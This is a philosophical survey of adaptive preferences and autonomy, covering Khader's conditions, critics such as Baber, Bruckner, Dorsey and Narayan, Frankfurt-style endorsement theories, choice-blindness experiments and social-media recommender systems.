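Adaptation can still affect the capability approach. In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns notes that a community that chooses its own list of capabilities by discussion may leave out those its members think they can never have. People may also fail to use a capability because they believe it is not for them. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's study of people born in Britain in 1970, which found that among those able to stay in full-time education at sixteen, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they did. A government that respects each teenager's decision to leave may be treating the effect of disadvantage as a free choice. Robeyns thinks adaptation is real, but she quotes the development scholar David Clark's judgment that the evidence gives the adaptation argument only limited support.

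### Khader's three conditions

In *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, Terlazzo (2014) criticizes Nussbaum for relying on the concept of adaptive preferences without ever clearly defining it. The philosopher Serene Khader defines the concept in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). Her definition has three conditions, which can be illustrated by the example of a woman who starves herself so that her husband can eat more than he needs.

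Her preference must be inconsistent with her basic flourishing, and it is, because she is undernourished. Khader keeps the idea of flourishing vague and minimal because cultures agree more about the basics of a good life than about the rest. Giving up an ambition to sing opera doesn't meet this condition, because people can flourish without singing.

She must also have formed the preference under conditions that do not support basic flourishing, such as in a community that feeds girls last and teaches them that they deserve less. A rich man who grew up with every advantage and ruins his health by drinking does not meet this condition. Khader avoids claiming that bad conditions cause such preferences. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she does not want to suggest that the people who have them are mere victims of their circumstances.

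Finally, there must be reason to expect the preference to change. In the version that Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes, these are preferences that "we believe people might be persuaded to transform" if they examined them and experienced better conditions. If the woman would eat properly once the household had enough food and she had discussed whether she deserved it, her preference is adaptive. A hermit who would fast in any society does not have an adaptive preference, even if he was born into a famine.

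Elsewhere in the book, Khader words this condition differently. In the version that LibreTexts quotes, an adaptive preference is one that we do not think the person would have formed under better conditions. Suppose the woman is now seventy and neither argument nor plenty of food will change her habits, but she would never have acquired them in a fairer community. Her preference is then adaptive on the second wording but not on the first. The first wording is more useful to an aid worker deciding whether to step in, because it concerns what might still change. The second seems more relevant to someone deciding whether her preference is good evidence of her welfare.

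On either wording, an outsider has to predict what a woman would want in circumstances she has never known, and may be tempted to predict what he wants for her. Khader's safeguard is an approach she calls deliberative perfectionism. Perfectionism is the view that some ways of living are better than others and that institutions may promote the better ones. Khader's version is deliberative because aid workers start with only a rough idea of flourishing, then work out with the people concerned what it means locally and what, if anything, to change.

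### Seeing adaptation where there is none

Khader still expects outsiders to make mistakes. They may blame a woman's psychology when she actually lacks options, for example by assuming that Vasanti stayed married for years because she liked it.

Observers may also miss a trade-off. Khader describes a woman who risks infection with HIV by having unprotected sex with her husband. An observer might conclude that she does not value her health or cannot stand up for herself. But she accepts the risk because refusing could anger the husband, on whom she depends for income and physical safety. In her review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ann Cudd calls the example odd, because the woman may simply be choosing the lesser of two immediate evils, when she could die later of HIV or sooner of starvation or assault. Her objection seems to support Khader's warning, since an observer who looked only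 at the woman's health would have misjudged her.

The remaining mistake is to confuse difference with deprivation, by failing to see that people can flourish in an unfamiliar way of life. Lemay (2020), in *Erreur de diagnostic*, links this danger to who usually makes the diagnosis. Much of the literature consists of scholars at Western universities discussing poor women elsewhere, and critics such as Uma Narayan and Harriet Baber reply that these women may be making sensible bargains. Lemay compares a woman in Asia who eats less because she thinks she deserves less than her husband with a Western woman who has risky cosmetic surgery to meet an ideal of beauty. Anyone who considers the first preference adaptive and the second a matter of personal taste should be able to say which of Khader's conditions distinguishes them.

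Cudd raises a more basic objection. Khader accepts that a rational choice can result from an adaptive preference, and says that outsiders should then change the conditions rather than the preference. Cudd asks why anyone should call such a preference adaptive, when nothing is wrong with it and the person has merely chosen under bad conditions. The wife who risks HIV may be an example, since she might insist on protection once she had her own income.

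### Are such preferences autonomous?

Khader (2009), in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy*, argues that classifying adaptive preferences as non-autonomous does not work. This approach would let institutions set the preferences aside because of how people formed them, without taking sides on how people should live. But Khader argues that theories that define autonomy by a procedure, such as reflecting on one's motives, pick out the wrong preferences and give institutions poor guidance. For example, a wife may have thought hard about an abusive marriage and decided to stay. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, the philosopher Marilyn Friedman accepts that such a preference could in principle be autonomous. Many harmless preferences, meanwhile, would fail a test of reflection because people have never thought about them.

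On other theories, some preferences, such as a wish to be subservient, cannot be autonomous because of their content. In the 2011 book, Khader objects that these theories would have aid workers urge people to abandon their existing values. She also thinks that people with adaptive preferences fail to want what is good for them only in some respects, and that an aid worker can build on the ways they already resist. Nussbaum's examples support this view. Jayamma accepted unequal wages but fiercely defended her bodily integrity, while Vasanti, who put up with violence, wanted more control over her income.

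In a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Cudd argues that Khader's case against substantive theories is mistaken because it draws a metaphysical conclusion from moral or practical premises. Telling a woman that her preferences are not her own may be disrespectful or useless, but it could still be true. This objection seems right, but it does not answer Khader's claim that procedural theories classify the cases wrongly, which would be a fault in those theories even if nobody acted on them.

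Ordinary opinion is closer to Khader's side. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey experiment, asked lay people about a woman who endures domestic violence. They often thought that she had adapted her attitudes to her situation, and tended to regard those attitudes as rational, free and reflective of who she was. Their answers varied with their gender and politics, but not with the culture in which the story was set. Some also tended to blame her. Popular agreement cannot show that such a woman is autonomous, and the blame complicates the idea that calling her autonomous is respectful, because people who think that someone freely accepts abuse may find it easier to hold her responsible for it.

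### Who decides what counts as flourishing?

Khader concluded in 2009 that identifying adaptive preferences requires a theory of the good, and Nussbaum's comparison with the opera singer leads to the same conclusion. If two people adapted by the same process, we can distinguish their cases only by judging the value of what they gave up. If we judge wrongly, we may mistake a sound preference for a product of deprivation.

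The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) against dismissing disabled people's contentment as mere adaptation. Many disabled people say that they are content and would not choose to be rid of their disability. Dismissing what they say assumes that disability is bad for people, which is what they deny. A blind woman's contentment might need a special explanation if blindness made her life worse, but until someone shows that it does, her own account is among the best evidence there is. The reasoning used to dismiss her account would also let a society that thought it bad to be gay dismiss what every contented gay person says.

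This problem does not arise to the same degree for the women in Andhra Pradesh. Malnutrition causes illness and death, which doctors can establish without asking malnourished people whether they mind. The women also had not compared life with and without enough food and found that they liked hunger. A blind woman knows she is blind and knows a good deal about what it is like, but these women did not know they were malnourished.

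Barnes's objection also applies more to some standards than to others. Khader requires that an adaptive preference be likely to change under better conditions, which gives disabled people some protection from the objection's main worry, that their preferences will be wrongly dismissed. If a deaf man would still prefer to be deaf after moving to a town full of interpreters, his preference is not adaptive, however badly his present town treats him. Nussbaum's list is more open to the objection because it includes being able to use the senses and to move freely from place to place. A wheelchair user may fall short if moving freely means walking, but not if it means getting where she wants to go.

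Terlazzo's *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully* (2016) instead applies the standard to the options people have, not to what they prefer. Suppose two women both want to stay at home and raise children. The first could have studied or taken a job, but the second had no alternative. Only the second woman's preference is suspect, and nobody has to tell her that staying at home is a bad way to live. The approach also covers the prisoner who trains herself to stop wanting to leave her cell, even though her preference passes both of Colburn's conditions.

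Someone still has to decide which options are good enough, so the approach relies on a theory of the good at an earlier step. That theory can be less divisive, since people may agree that every woman should be able to study but disagree about whether study makes for a better life. If the required options include being free of disability, however, disabled people's preferences become suspect again. The approach may also cast doubt on too many preferences. People who grew up poor had few good options when they formed many of their preferences, including a love of their families or their religion that they might have had anyway.

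On Khader's definition, none of the four residents has an adaptive preference if the bus line was only a convenience. If they need it to reach work or a doctor, each of them has one, including Carla and Dan, provided that the resident would probably want the line after reconsidering and living with a decent service.

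## The case for taking preferences as they stand

Elster, Sen, Nussbaum and Khader all give outsiders some reason to doubt what contented people seem to want. Other philosophers think such doubts are usually mistaken. Harriet Baber holds that most people who put up with bad conditions would still prefer better ones. Donald Bruckner argues that adapting is often rational, and Dale Dorsey denies that adaptation is ever the real fault in a preference. Uma Narayan argues that a normal adult's choices deserve respect if nobody has coerced her.

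### Blaming the options

Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, distinguishes preferring something from desiring it. She treats a desire as a felt state, such as a craving, that lasts only as long as it is felt. A preference is a disposition to choose, so someone prefers X to Y if she would choose X over Y after due deliberation and with all the relevant information. People can therefore be wrong about their own preferences. A student who enrols in Spanish because she has never heard of Sanskrit may prefer Sanskrit. People can also prefer something they no longer desire. Baber, on a diet, no longer craves cheese and walks past the cheese counter by habit, but she still prefers cheese to tofu because she would eat it if it were not fattening.

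According to Baber, Jayamma accepts her wages at the brick kiln although she would prefer a better job. She judges from what happens to other women like her that she will not get one, and she would rather do her present job without frustration than with it. Vasanti, similarly, preferred a home without beatings, but she preferred a home with them to living on the street. She left once her family, contrary to custom, took her back. Baber doubts that the malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh would have turned down clean water before the government programme, which she thinks only taught them what they could get.

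If Baber is right, a utilitarian has good reason to improve these women's lives, because they are badly off by their own preference rankings. She would give them money and public services, and finds it insulting to send aid workers to correct their attitudes. Her account also answers Elster's complaint that a utilitarian must think the fox loses nothing. The fox does lose something if he would jump for the grapes once he could reach them, though we never learn from the fable whether he would.

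Surveys on domestic violence seem to count against Baber. In Rwanda, 96 per cent of women said that a husband could be justified in beating his wife. Baber replies that respondents may have taken this as a question about local rules rather than about right and wrong. Among Nigerian women, the share who agreed fell from 44 per cent in 2003 to 21 per cent in 2013, and a study of seven African countries found that education and household wealth were the most consistent predictors of rejecting the practice. Baber infers that women who learn about other ways of life start to distinguish what their community permits from what it should permit. But schooling might also change women's values, which would explain the figures equally well.

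Baber does not quite take preferences as they stand, since she replaces what people say they want with what they would choose if informed. She also says that people may not accept a better offer immediately, because they have learned from experience that such schemes fail. This is plausible, but it risks making her view impossible to refute. If we treat a woman's acceptance of an offer as proof that she wanted it all along, and her refusal as proof only that she distrusts it, nothing she does could show that she has stopped wanting it. Baber's account explains Jayamma and Vasanti well, but it is much weaker at explaining a woman who goes on eating too little once her household has plenty, or the prisoner who trained herself to stop wanting to leave her cell.

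### When giving up is sensible

Bruckner accepts that preferences adapt but argues that many adaptive preferences are rational. According to Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Bruckner considers an adaptive preference rational if the person would "endorse it upon reflection". The person need not have acquired the preference autonomously, as long as they could autonomously keep it. Breakey gives the example of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her talent. She is now free of them and loves the game, so stopping her from playing would harm her, however badly her parents behaved.

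Breakey argues that most people would endorse many of their adaptations because they want to be happy. He draws on the Stoics and Epicureans, who taught that wanting what one cannot get causes disappointment and anxiety and uses up effort that could go towards something attainable. This explains why nothing seems wrong with Nussbaum giving up opera, or with the injured runner losing interest in running.

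Some preferences fail Bruckner's test. The fox, for example, would presumably not endorse his opinion of grapes he has never tasted. Breakey takes another example from the Stoic philosopher Epictetus, who described girls adorning themselves because they see that men value them only for pleasure. If they do so because they know of no other way to be happy, they would probably not endorse the preference once they knew more.

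Breakey agrees with Baber that Vasanti never came to prefer the abuse, but they disagree about why she stayed in the marriage for years. Baber thinks she calculated soundly from the evidence she had, whereas Breakey thinks she was resigned, a state in which people learn that nothing they do will help or that their happiness does not matter. The difference matters in practice because a resigned person may not respond to a new option that a calculating one would take at once.

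The test works less well for a woman who eats little because she thinks she deserves less than her husband. She may judge her preference by that same belief, and so endorse it.

Breakey himself limits what an adapted preference can justify. Suppose a woman lives in a society that closes careers to women, and she stops wanting one. He thinks others should respect her decision if she turns down a job, but that her preference is no reason to keep jobs from her daughters, who may not face the same obstacles. One could add that her reason for adapting weakens once a career becomes possible. She may since have found other reasons to like her life as it is. But if she stopped wanting a career only because wanting it was futile, her preference is little help in deciding whether to make careers available.

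### Is adaptation the problem at all?

In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, Dorsey (2018) starts from the common belief that preferences matter to morality, to a person's own good and to political justice, but that adaptive preferences are an exception. He argues that any problem with these preferences does not come from their having adapted.

One way to test this claim is to compare people who have the same preference but acquired it differently. Two women might both eat so little that they are ill, one because she got used to scarcity and the other because she copied a diet from a magazine, despite growing up with plenty. If eating more would be good for the first, it would also be good for the second, even though only the first adapted to a lack of food.

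Several accounts already discussed support Dorsey here. Colburn objects to covert influence, which also affects a cinema audience that has not adapted to anything. Nussbaum objects when people do not want what they have a right to, and Khader's definition does not require that bad conditions caused the preference. Adaptation is not required for any of these faults and does not guarantee even one of them.

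*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* answers Dorsey by arguing that some people adapt in a faulty way, by changing the meaning of the reasons behind their new preference. For example, a man who wanted a challenging job and failed to get one might come to call his dull job challenging because it is hard to stay awake. The job is not challenging in the sense that gave him a reason to want such work. Dorsey could reply that the fault is still the man's bad reasoning, which a flatterer might also have induced.

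Dorsey's argument leaves open whether adaptation is a useful warning sign that a preference is faulty. An official who cannot tell whether a preference rests on bad reasoning may still know that the person had few options. If preferences formed with few options are more often faulty, the official has a reason to look more closely, but not yet a reason to discount the preference.

### Veils, bundles and a thin standard of autonomy

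Narayan (2002), in *Minds of Their Own*, criticises two stereotypes of women in other cultures. The "prisoner of patriarchy" wears a veil only because others force her to, and the "dupe of patriarchy" wears one because she accepts everything her culture teaches. Narayan finds that neither fits the women of the Pirzada, a Sufi community in India, who live in relative seclusion at home and veil in public. They complain that the burqa makes them giddy in hot weather, trip into drains and look like water buffaloes. They know that seclusion has limited their education, and call themselves "frogs in a well". But many also regard the burqa as part of who they are, and care about their reputation in the community. Some like being able to go out in old clothes, or to slip off to the cinema when their husbands think they are at the bazaar.

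Narayan describes such women as choosing a bundle of things they want and things they don't, without the power to separate them. The wife who risks HIV to keep her income and physical safety is also choosing a bundle. Baber uses the same idea, but the Pirzada women complicate her prediction that people will take something better when they can. These women value some of what veiling gives them, so it is hard to say how many would stop if they faced no penalty for stopping.

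Narayan argues that respect for these choices should not depend on a demanding test of autonomy. She proposes a thin standard, on which a choice is autonomous if the person is a normal adult with no serious cognitive or emotional impairment and nobody literally coerces her. Heavy social pressure does not disqualify a choice, even if the person had only one morally acceptable option. Her main aim is to limit what a state may do by force. She compares compulsory unveiling to letting police threaten women who wear make-up with arrest and manhandle them while they scrub it off. She does support policies that give women more options through education and employment.

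The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a thin standard may suit relations between citizens and the state, but objects that it overlooks the complex effects of oppressive norms on people's agency. The woman who starves herself for her husband meets the standard if nobody threatens her, even though she is malnourished. The wife who risks HIV is a harder case, because her fear of violence may amount to coercion. The standard also accepts most preferences produced by manipulation. The people who want ice cream because of hidden frames in a film meet it, because they are normal adults and nobody has coerced them.

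### Desires deformed by oppression

Theorists of oppression reply that some people really do stop wanting better things. Ann Cudd calls a person's desires deformed when oppression has led her to want what keeps her oppressed and to lose interest in goods she would otherwise want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Paul Benson. An eighteen-year-old college student does well in her studies and has many friends, but she feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look", and she spends a great deal of time and money on her hair, make-up and body. Unlike Jayamma, she could have something better simply by stopping. She might lose some approval, but her wish to look right may persist even where nobody else cares. Narayan herself observes that subtle oppression can be harder to notice than blatant oppression, which may apply to the student.

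The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Anita Superson among feminists who tend to assume that deformed desires are incompatible with rational and autonomous choice, or at least arise only where autonomy is already damaged. If so, Bruckner's test is unreliable in these cases, because it asks a person to judge her preference using abilities that oppression may have impaired. The encyclopedia's *Feminist Moral Psychology* (2009) adds that deformed desires respond to unjust conditions, and that satisfying them does not benefit the people who have them. Dorsey could accept both points, since injustice and lack of benefit are faults whether or not a preference is adaptive.

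Cudd gives another reason not to leave such preferences alone. In her review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she notes that reformers feel cruel taking away what the oppressed say they want, but also that people who prefer oppressive conditions help to keep them going, which she suggests harms others. A mother who prefers to eat last, for example, may teach her daughters to do the same. This could justify changing the custom for the daughters' sake, which is not paternalism towards the mother, but it gives no reason to doubt that the mother knows what is good for herself.

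### Having no better option and not wanting one

Baber and Cudd may each be right about different people. Both expect that oppressed women would want more in better conditions, but Baber thinks they already prefer it, whereas Cudd thinks some have lost a desire they would have had in a fairer society. Their current choices cannot settle this, because those choices show only how they rank the options they have. If they were given a better option, the women Baber describes would take it, while those Cudd describes as having lost the desire would turn it down, even if they understood the offer, trusted it and would lose nothing else by accepting.

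Suppose the owner of a brick kiln offered better-paid jobs to some of the women working there, chosen at random. Researchers could first ask all the women privately whether they would take such a job, then see who accepts and ask those who refuse why. If some fear that the job will not last or that their husbands will object, the researchers could arrange a guarantee or private payment and repeat the offer. Women who accept the first credible offer fit Baber's account. Women who still refuse when they have no practical reason to do so probably don't want the job. If their daughters, growing up with such jobs open to women, usually want them, that would be some evidence for Cudd's explanation. Acceptance after a course on women's rights would be harder to interpret, because the course might have changed what the women wanted as well as what they knew.

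Baber recognises one group who did turn down something better. During a bank robbery in Stockholm in 1973, hostages became attached to their captors and rejected help from officials. One hostage, Kristin Ehnmark, begged the prime minister by telephone to let her leave with the robbers. She might have thought this safer than a police assault, so the call alone is weak evidence that her values had changed. But she later said that one's values do change in such a situation, and she kept meeting one of the captors after the danger had passed. Baber considers such changes rare, both among hostages and among deprived women, but she discusses only a handful of life stories, which is too few to establish how rare they are.

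Someone who persistently refuses the better option does not want it, but her refusal does not show that anything is wrong with her preference. A hermit, for example, may turn down every meal and fully understand what he is doing.

Narayan's thin standard accepts all four residents' preferences about the bus line, including Dan's, because the residents are normal adults whom nobody coerced. Baber, Bruckner and Dorsey would not discount any of the four preferences merely because it had adapted. But if Ana would choose the bus once it was running again, Baber would say that she had preferred it all along.

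## Endorsement: a preference is yours if you stand behind it

Bruckner counts an adaptive preference as rational if the person would endorse it on reflection. Many philosophers use a similar test to decide whether a preference is really someone's own. On an endorsement account, a preference is a person's own if she approves of it on reflection, regardless of how she came to have it or whether it is good for her.

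### Frankfurt's addicts

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known version of this idea in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which Watson (1982) included in the collection *Free Will*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. Frankfurt thinks that many animals make choices, but that only humans seem to want their own desires to be different.

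Frankfurt distinguishes wanting to have a desire from wanting to act on it. He imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better. The doctor does not want to take the drug, and may even arrange things so that he can't. Frankfurt is concerned with second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act.

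Frankfurt illustrates this with three addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win. When he gives in, the craving that moves him is literally his. But he has sided with abstinence, so Frankfurt thinks he can meaningfully say that a force other than his own made him take the drug. The second addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may have the same conflicting desires but does not care which prevails. He may plan cleverly to get the drug, but he never considers whether he wants his craving to move him. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it faded. He could not stop if he tried, yet Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug freely, because he has made the craving his own by wanting it to move him.

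If Frankfurt is right about the willing addict, a preference can be yours even if you could not have avoided it. Terlazzo would doubt the preference of a woman who wants to stay at home and never had an alternative, but Frankfurt would ask only whether she wants to be moved by that preference.

Endorsement in this sense requires neither self-examination nor good reasons. Some people want to be kind and are, without forethought or struggle. Frankfurt also allows that someone may form second-order volitions capriciously and on any basis.

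### Wholeheartedness, reflection and values

People can also be divided about which of their desires they want to act on. An addict might wish to be rid of his craving yet be rather proud of it. The philosopher Scanlon observes that, over twenty-five years, Frankfurt came to focus less on whether people act on the desires they want to act on and more on whether they identify wholeheartedly with those higher-order wants. The proud addict doesn't identify wholeheartedly with his wish to be rid of the craving, so neither the wish nor the craving is clearly his own.

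Gerald Dworkin, another American philosopher, defined autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order preferences and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences and values. He also required procedural independence, which, as Colburn explains, means that influences such as hypnotic suggestion must not have subverted the person's ability to reflect. His version therefore depends partly on how people come to approve of what they want. Dworkin admitted that he had no general account of which influences subvert reflection.

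Watson replaces Frankfurt's levels of desire with a distinction between wanting and valuing. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither sees any value in doing it. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would say define a good and defensible life if she were calm and not deceiving herself. Her action is unfree when her own desires stop her from doing what she most values.

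Wants that come from upbringing can conflict with a person's values, as those that come from appetite or temper can. Someone who learned early that divorce is always wrong may still recoil from it, feel guilty at the thought and even call it wicked, although she now sees no reason to stay married. Watson does not count this aversion among her values, because it comes only from her upbringing and she no longer endorses it.

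### The appeal to liberals

These accounts place no limit on what an autonomous person may want. Someone can autonomously devote her life to her family or her religion, or leave both, if she stands behind what she does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this neutrality is a large part of why the accounts attract feminist philosophers, many of whom had distrusted autonomy because they associated it with the self-made man who needs nobody.

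Neutrality also separates being autonomous from choosing well. If only good choices could be autonomous, anyone who disapproved of a person's choice could say it was not really hers, override it, and claim to be respecting her autonomy.

Endorsement accounts also let people decide for themselves whether a preference is their own. Nussbaum's and Khader's accounts require a view of which goods are central to a life, and Barnes showed how such a view could lead people to dismiss a blind woman's contentment. On an endorsement account, the blind woman's preference is her own if she stands behind it. A state whose citizens disagree about how to live can apply this test without taking sides.

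### Why should the higher desire win?

A second-order desire is still a desire, and Watson asks why it should have any special authority to represent the person. Someone might not care which of her second-order desires prevails, just as the wanton does not care which of his cravings prevails. If she needs a third-order desire to make a second-order one her own, she will need a fourth-order desire to approve the third, and so on.

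Frankfurt had anticipated this. When someone commits himself decisively to a desire, he wrote, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. A man who wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work can refuse to consider whether he wants to want that. Watson called this refusal arbitrary. Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt took up the criticism in a later essay, *Identification and Wholeheartedness*, where he compared the man's decision to stop asking with checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column twice can stop without being arbitrary if he is confident that another check would give the same answer. Frankfurt (2005) later gave much of the role of decisive commitment to reason and love, which he thought both motivate people decisively and limit what they can bring themselves to do.

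The comparison with arithmetic has a weakness, because a sum has a correct answer however confident anyone is about it. A person who no longer questions a desire is settled on it, but that doesn't make her right. Frankfurt can accept this, since he wants to know whose desire it is, not whether it is good.

Approval alone may also be too weak a test. According to Killmister, in *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, Michael Bratman and David Velleman both pointed out that someone might approve of a desire out of depression or boredom. They therefore require that she treat the desire as a reason for acting. Killmister argues that this still fails to distinguish two kinds of approval. In her example, Sally knows that flying is safer than driving and considers her fear of flying irrational. She drives to her holiday anyway, because she regards the fear as part of who she is and thinks that ignoring it would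 be untrue to herself. She endorses the fear as a reason to act but not as a reasonable fear to have, so whether she stands behind it depends on which kind of approval is meant.

AI researchers who write about second-order preferences, which they call meta-preferences, have been cautious about how much authority to give them. Franklin and colleagues hold that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order preference. A man who faintly wishes he cared less about football may still care about it a great deal, and it would be odd to tell him that his love of the game is not his own.

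### The reluctant dishwasher

Friedman objected to Frankfurt's hierarchical theory with the example of an obedient wife whose upbringing taught her to want only obedient desires, but who strongly prefers not to wash the dishes. On Frankfurt's theory, her reluctance is like the unwilling addict's craving, a force she has rejected as not her own. Many people would say that the reluctance is more her own than the wish to be rid of it.

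Colburn thinks the example works because we suspect that someone has brainwashed her into wanting to be obedient. If so, the problem is how she came to have that wish, and we cannot tell that from the wish's place in a hierarchy of desires.

A defender of endorsement could reply that we side with her reluctance because it is better for her, not because it is more truly hers. Suppose a man's parents drilled honesty into him, and he badly wants to cheat at cards but wishes he didn't want to. His desires have the same structure as hers, and his upbringing may have been as strict. Yet few people would say that his real self is the one that wants to cheat. This comparison weakens Friedman's objection but does not defeat it, because someone may think that the man's parents gave him reasons for honesty while hers gave her only orders.

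### The Deferential Wife

The philosopher Thomas Hill described a character, the Deferential Wife, who has no such conflict. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, she wears the clothes her husband prefers, entertains the guests he chooses, and moves to a new city for his career without giving much weight to her own friendships. He does not defer to her in return. She tends not to form interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. Andrea Westlund observes that she seems entirely unambivalent about this, so she appears to meet even the requirement of wholeheartedness.

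Susan Babbitt concludes that Frankfurt's kind of account must be wrong. In her view, habitual servility defines the wife's sense of self, and a self of that kind cannot be autonomous. Friedman treats autonomy as a matter of degree. If deferring reflects the wife's deepest commitments, her preference passes the threshold for autonomy, but she is less autonomous than a woman who rejects norms that devalue autonomy. Westlund argues that a woman can be freely and authentically committed to norms that subordinate her, provided that she is answerable to others for that commitment. If her sister asks why she gave up her friends, for example, she should be prepared to take the question seriously and answer for herself.

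Westlund's proposal seems the best of these for anyone who values neutrality, because it does not rule out deference as such. A nun who has vowed obedience could meet its condition. Babbitt's response gives up the neutrality that made endorsement attractive, and Friedman's gives up some of it.

The example also shows how little a person may be endorsing. In a footnote, Frankfurt mentions someone who admires another man so much that he wants to be moved by whatever moves that man, without knowing what it is. The Deferential Wife may likewise approve of deferring to her husband without having considered whether she approves of moving to the new city, so an official who asked what she wanted might learn only what her husband wanted.

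### Planting the approval with the desire

The Deferential Wife acquired her attitudes over the course of her life, but a hypnotist might implant a desire together with wholehearted approval of it, and the subject would then meet Frankfurt's conditions at once. *Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr 2018) adapts an example from Alfred Mele. Beth has worked for years to become a kind person. While she sleeps, psychologists erase her values and give her those of Chuck, who trained himself to enjoy cruelty without guilt. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, but when she reflects on it she finds it fits her values perfectly, and she kills him.

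Beth's desire also passes Watson's test, because she now values killing George. Watson admits that his theory shares this difficulty with Frankfurt's. He suggests that the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose rulers condition them to be content, might have all the second-order volitions that Frankfurt requires.

Frankfurt answered that origins do not matter. In 1971, he considered a willing addict whom someone else had deliberately addicted. He thought that the addict and the person who addicted him might both be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug, just as two people who flick separate switches at the same moment can each be fully responsible for turning on a light. In a later passage that Cyr quotes, he added that someone given a whole new character by a manipulator is responsible for what she then does. Circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and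 Frankfurt saw no relevant difference between natural causes and another person's designs.

Cyr supports him with an argument about childhood. If anyone ever acts freely, she must do so for a first time, and she then acts from a character she had no control over. So an unchosen character cannot by itself make someone unfree. Cyr accepts that Beth is less free than most adults, because she had less control over what she has become, but denies that she is entirely unfree.

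This argument succeeds against the view that people must have chosen the character they act from, but it does not show that all unchosen origins are alike. A child's first values do not replace any others, whereas Beth's new values replaced ones she had worked for and would have defended. Mele and John Christman, among others, conclude that a preference's history matters as well as whether the person now endorses it.

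Frankfurt and Cyr also write mainly about freedom and responsibility. Suppose the psychologists had instead made Beth want to give them her savings and approve of that desire. One could hold her responsible for the gift and still doubt that her preference was evidence of what was good for her.

### Defending answers they never gave

A simple trick may change what people endorse, even without hypnosis. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), by Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg, reports an experiment in which 160 people filled in a paper survey of their moral opinions, on both general principles and issues then in the news. When participants folded the first page over the back of the clipboard, a patch of paper carrying some of the statements stuck there, exposing altered statements underneath. Someone who had agreed that a practice should be allowed now appeared to have agreed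 that it should be forbidden. The researchers then asked participants to explain some of their answers, including two that the trick had reversed. Sixty-nine per cent failed to detect at least one of the reversals, and participants often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. The researchers call this choice blindness.

In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Johansson, Strandberg and colleagues report trying a similar trick during a Swedish general election. They asked voters about issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, then secretly moved the voters' answers towards the opposing side. Participants noticed no more than 22 per cent of the altered answers, and 92 per cent of participants accepted the resulting overall score. Afterwards, 48 per cent were willing to consider voting for the other coalition,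 whereas ordinary polls had found at most 10 per cent of voters open to switching.

Some of these changes last. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg and colleagues altered some of the answers that 140 people gave to political questions. They asked one group only to confirm the answers and another to give arguments for them as well. Participants corrected only half of the altered answers. A week later, their attitudes on the same issues had shifted towards the false answers, considerably more among those who had given arguments. A second experiment with 232 people had the same result.

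These participants endorsed attitudes and gave reasons for them because they were wrong about what they had said. So a sincere and articulate defence of a preference is weak evidence that the person had it before anyone asked. Defending the preference may even help to make it their own, which is a problem for a test that requires people to reflect and report back.

Frankfurt could reply that if participants did come to stand behind the new attitudes, those attitudes became their own, regardless of the cause. But then an experimenter can use a simple trick to change which political preferences are a person's own in a few minutes, and ownership that changes so easily seems to carry little authority. A better reply is that the experiments changed answers to single survey questions, on which many people may have had no settled view. It is hard to imagine the trick working on someone's feelings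 about her children. Endorsement may be much better evidence of ownership when it has lasted for years and withstood challenges than when someone gives it once to an interviewer.

### Recommenders and reflective approval

Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, uses Frankfurt's theory to criticise the systems that choose what people see on social media. These systems rank posts largely by how users are likely to respond. In a simplified formula that Brown quotes, the predicted chance of a share counts ten times as much as that of a like, and the chance of a comment counts three times as much as that of a like. Longer expected viewing time also raises a post's score, while signs of clickbait, fake accounts or poor-quality news lower it.

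Suppose a user stops at a video for twelve seconds. She may enjoy such videos and want more of them, or she may consider them a waste of time. She may be watching because she hates what she sees, or she may not be watching because her husband has started talking to her. The system registers the same twelve seconds in each case and will probably recommend similar videos. Brown concludes that recommenders frustrate second-order desires by design, because they rely on behaviour that does not reveal those desires.

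Brown also cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), who let people set limits on their smartphone use that they could not easily override. Although nobody paid them to, 78 per cent set binding limits and kept them through the final weeks. The experiment reduced screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. Many of these people were apparently like the unwilling addict, though less desperate. But setting a limit is also behaviour, and here it revealed a second-order desire. The problem therefore lies with clicks and viewing time, which record what caught someone's attention, rather than with behavioural evidence in general.

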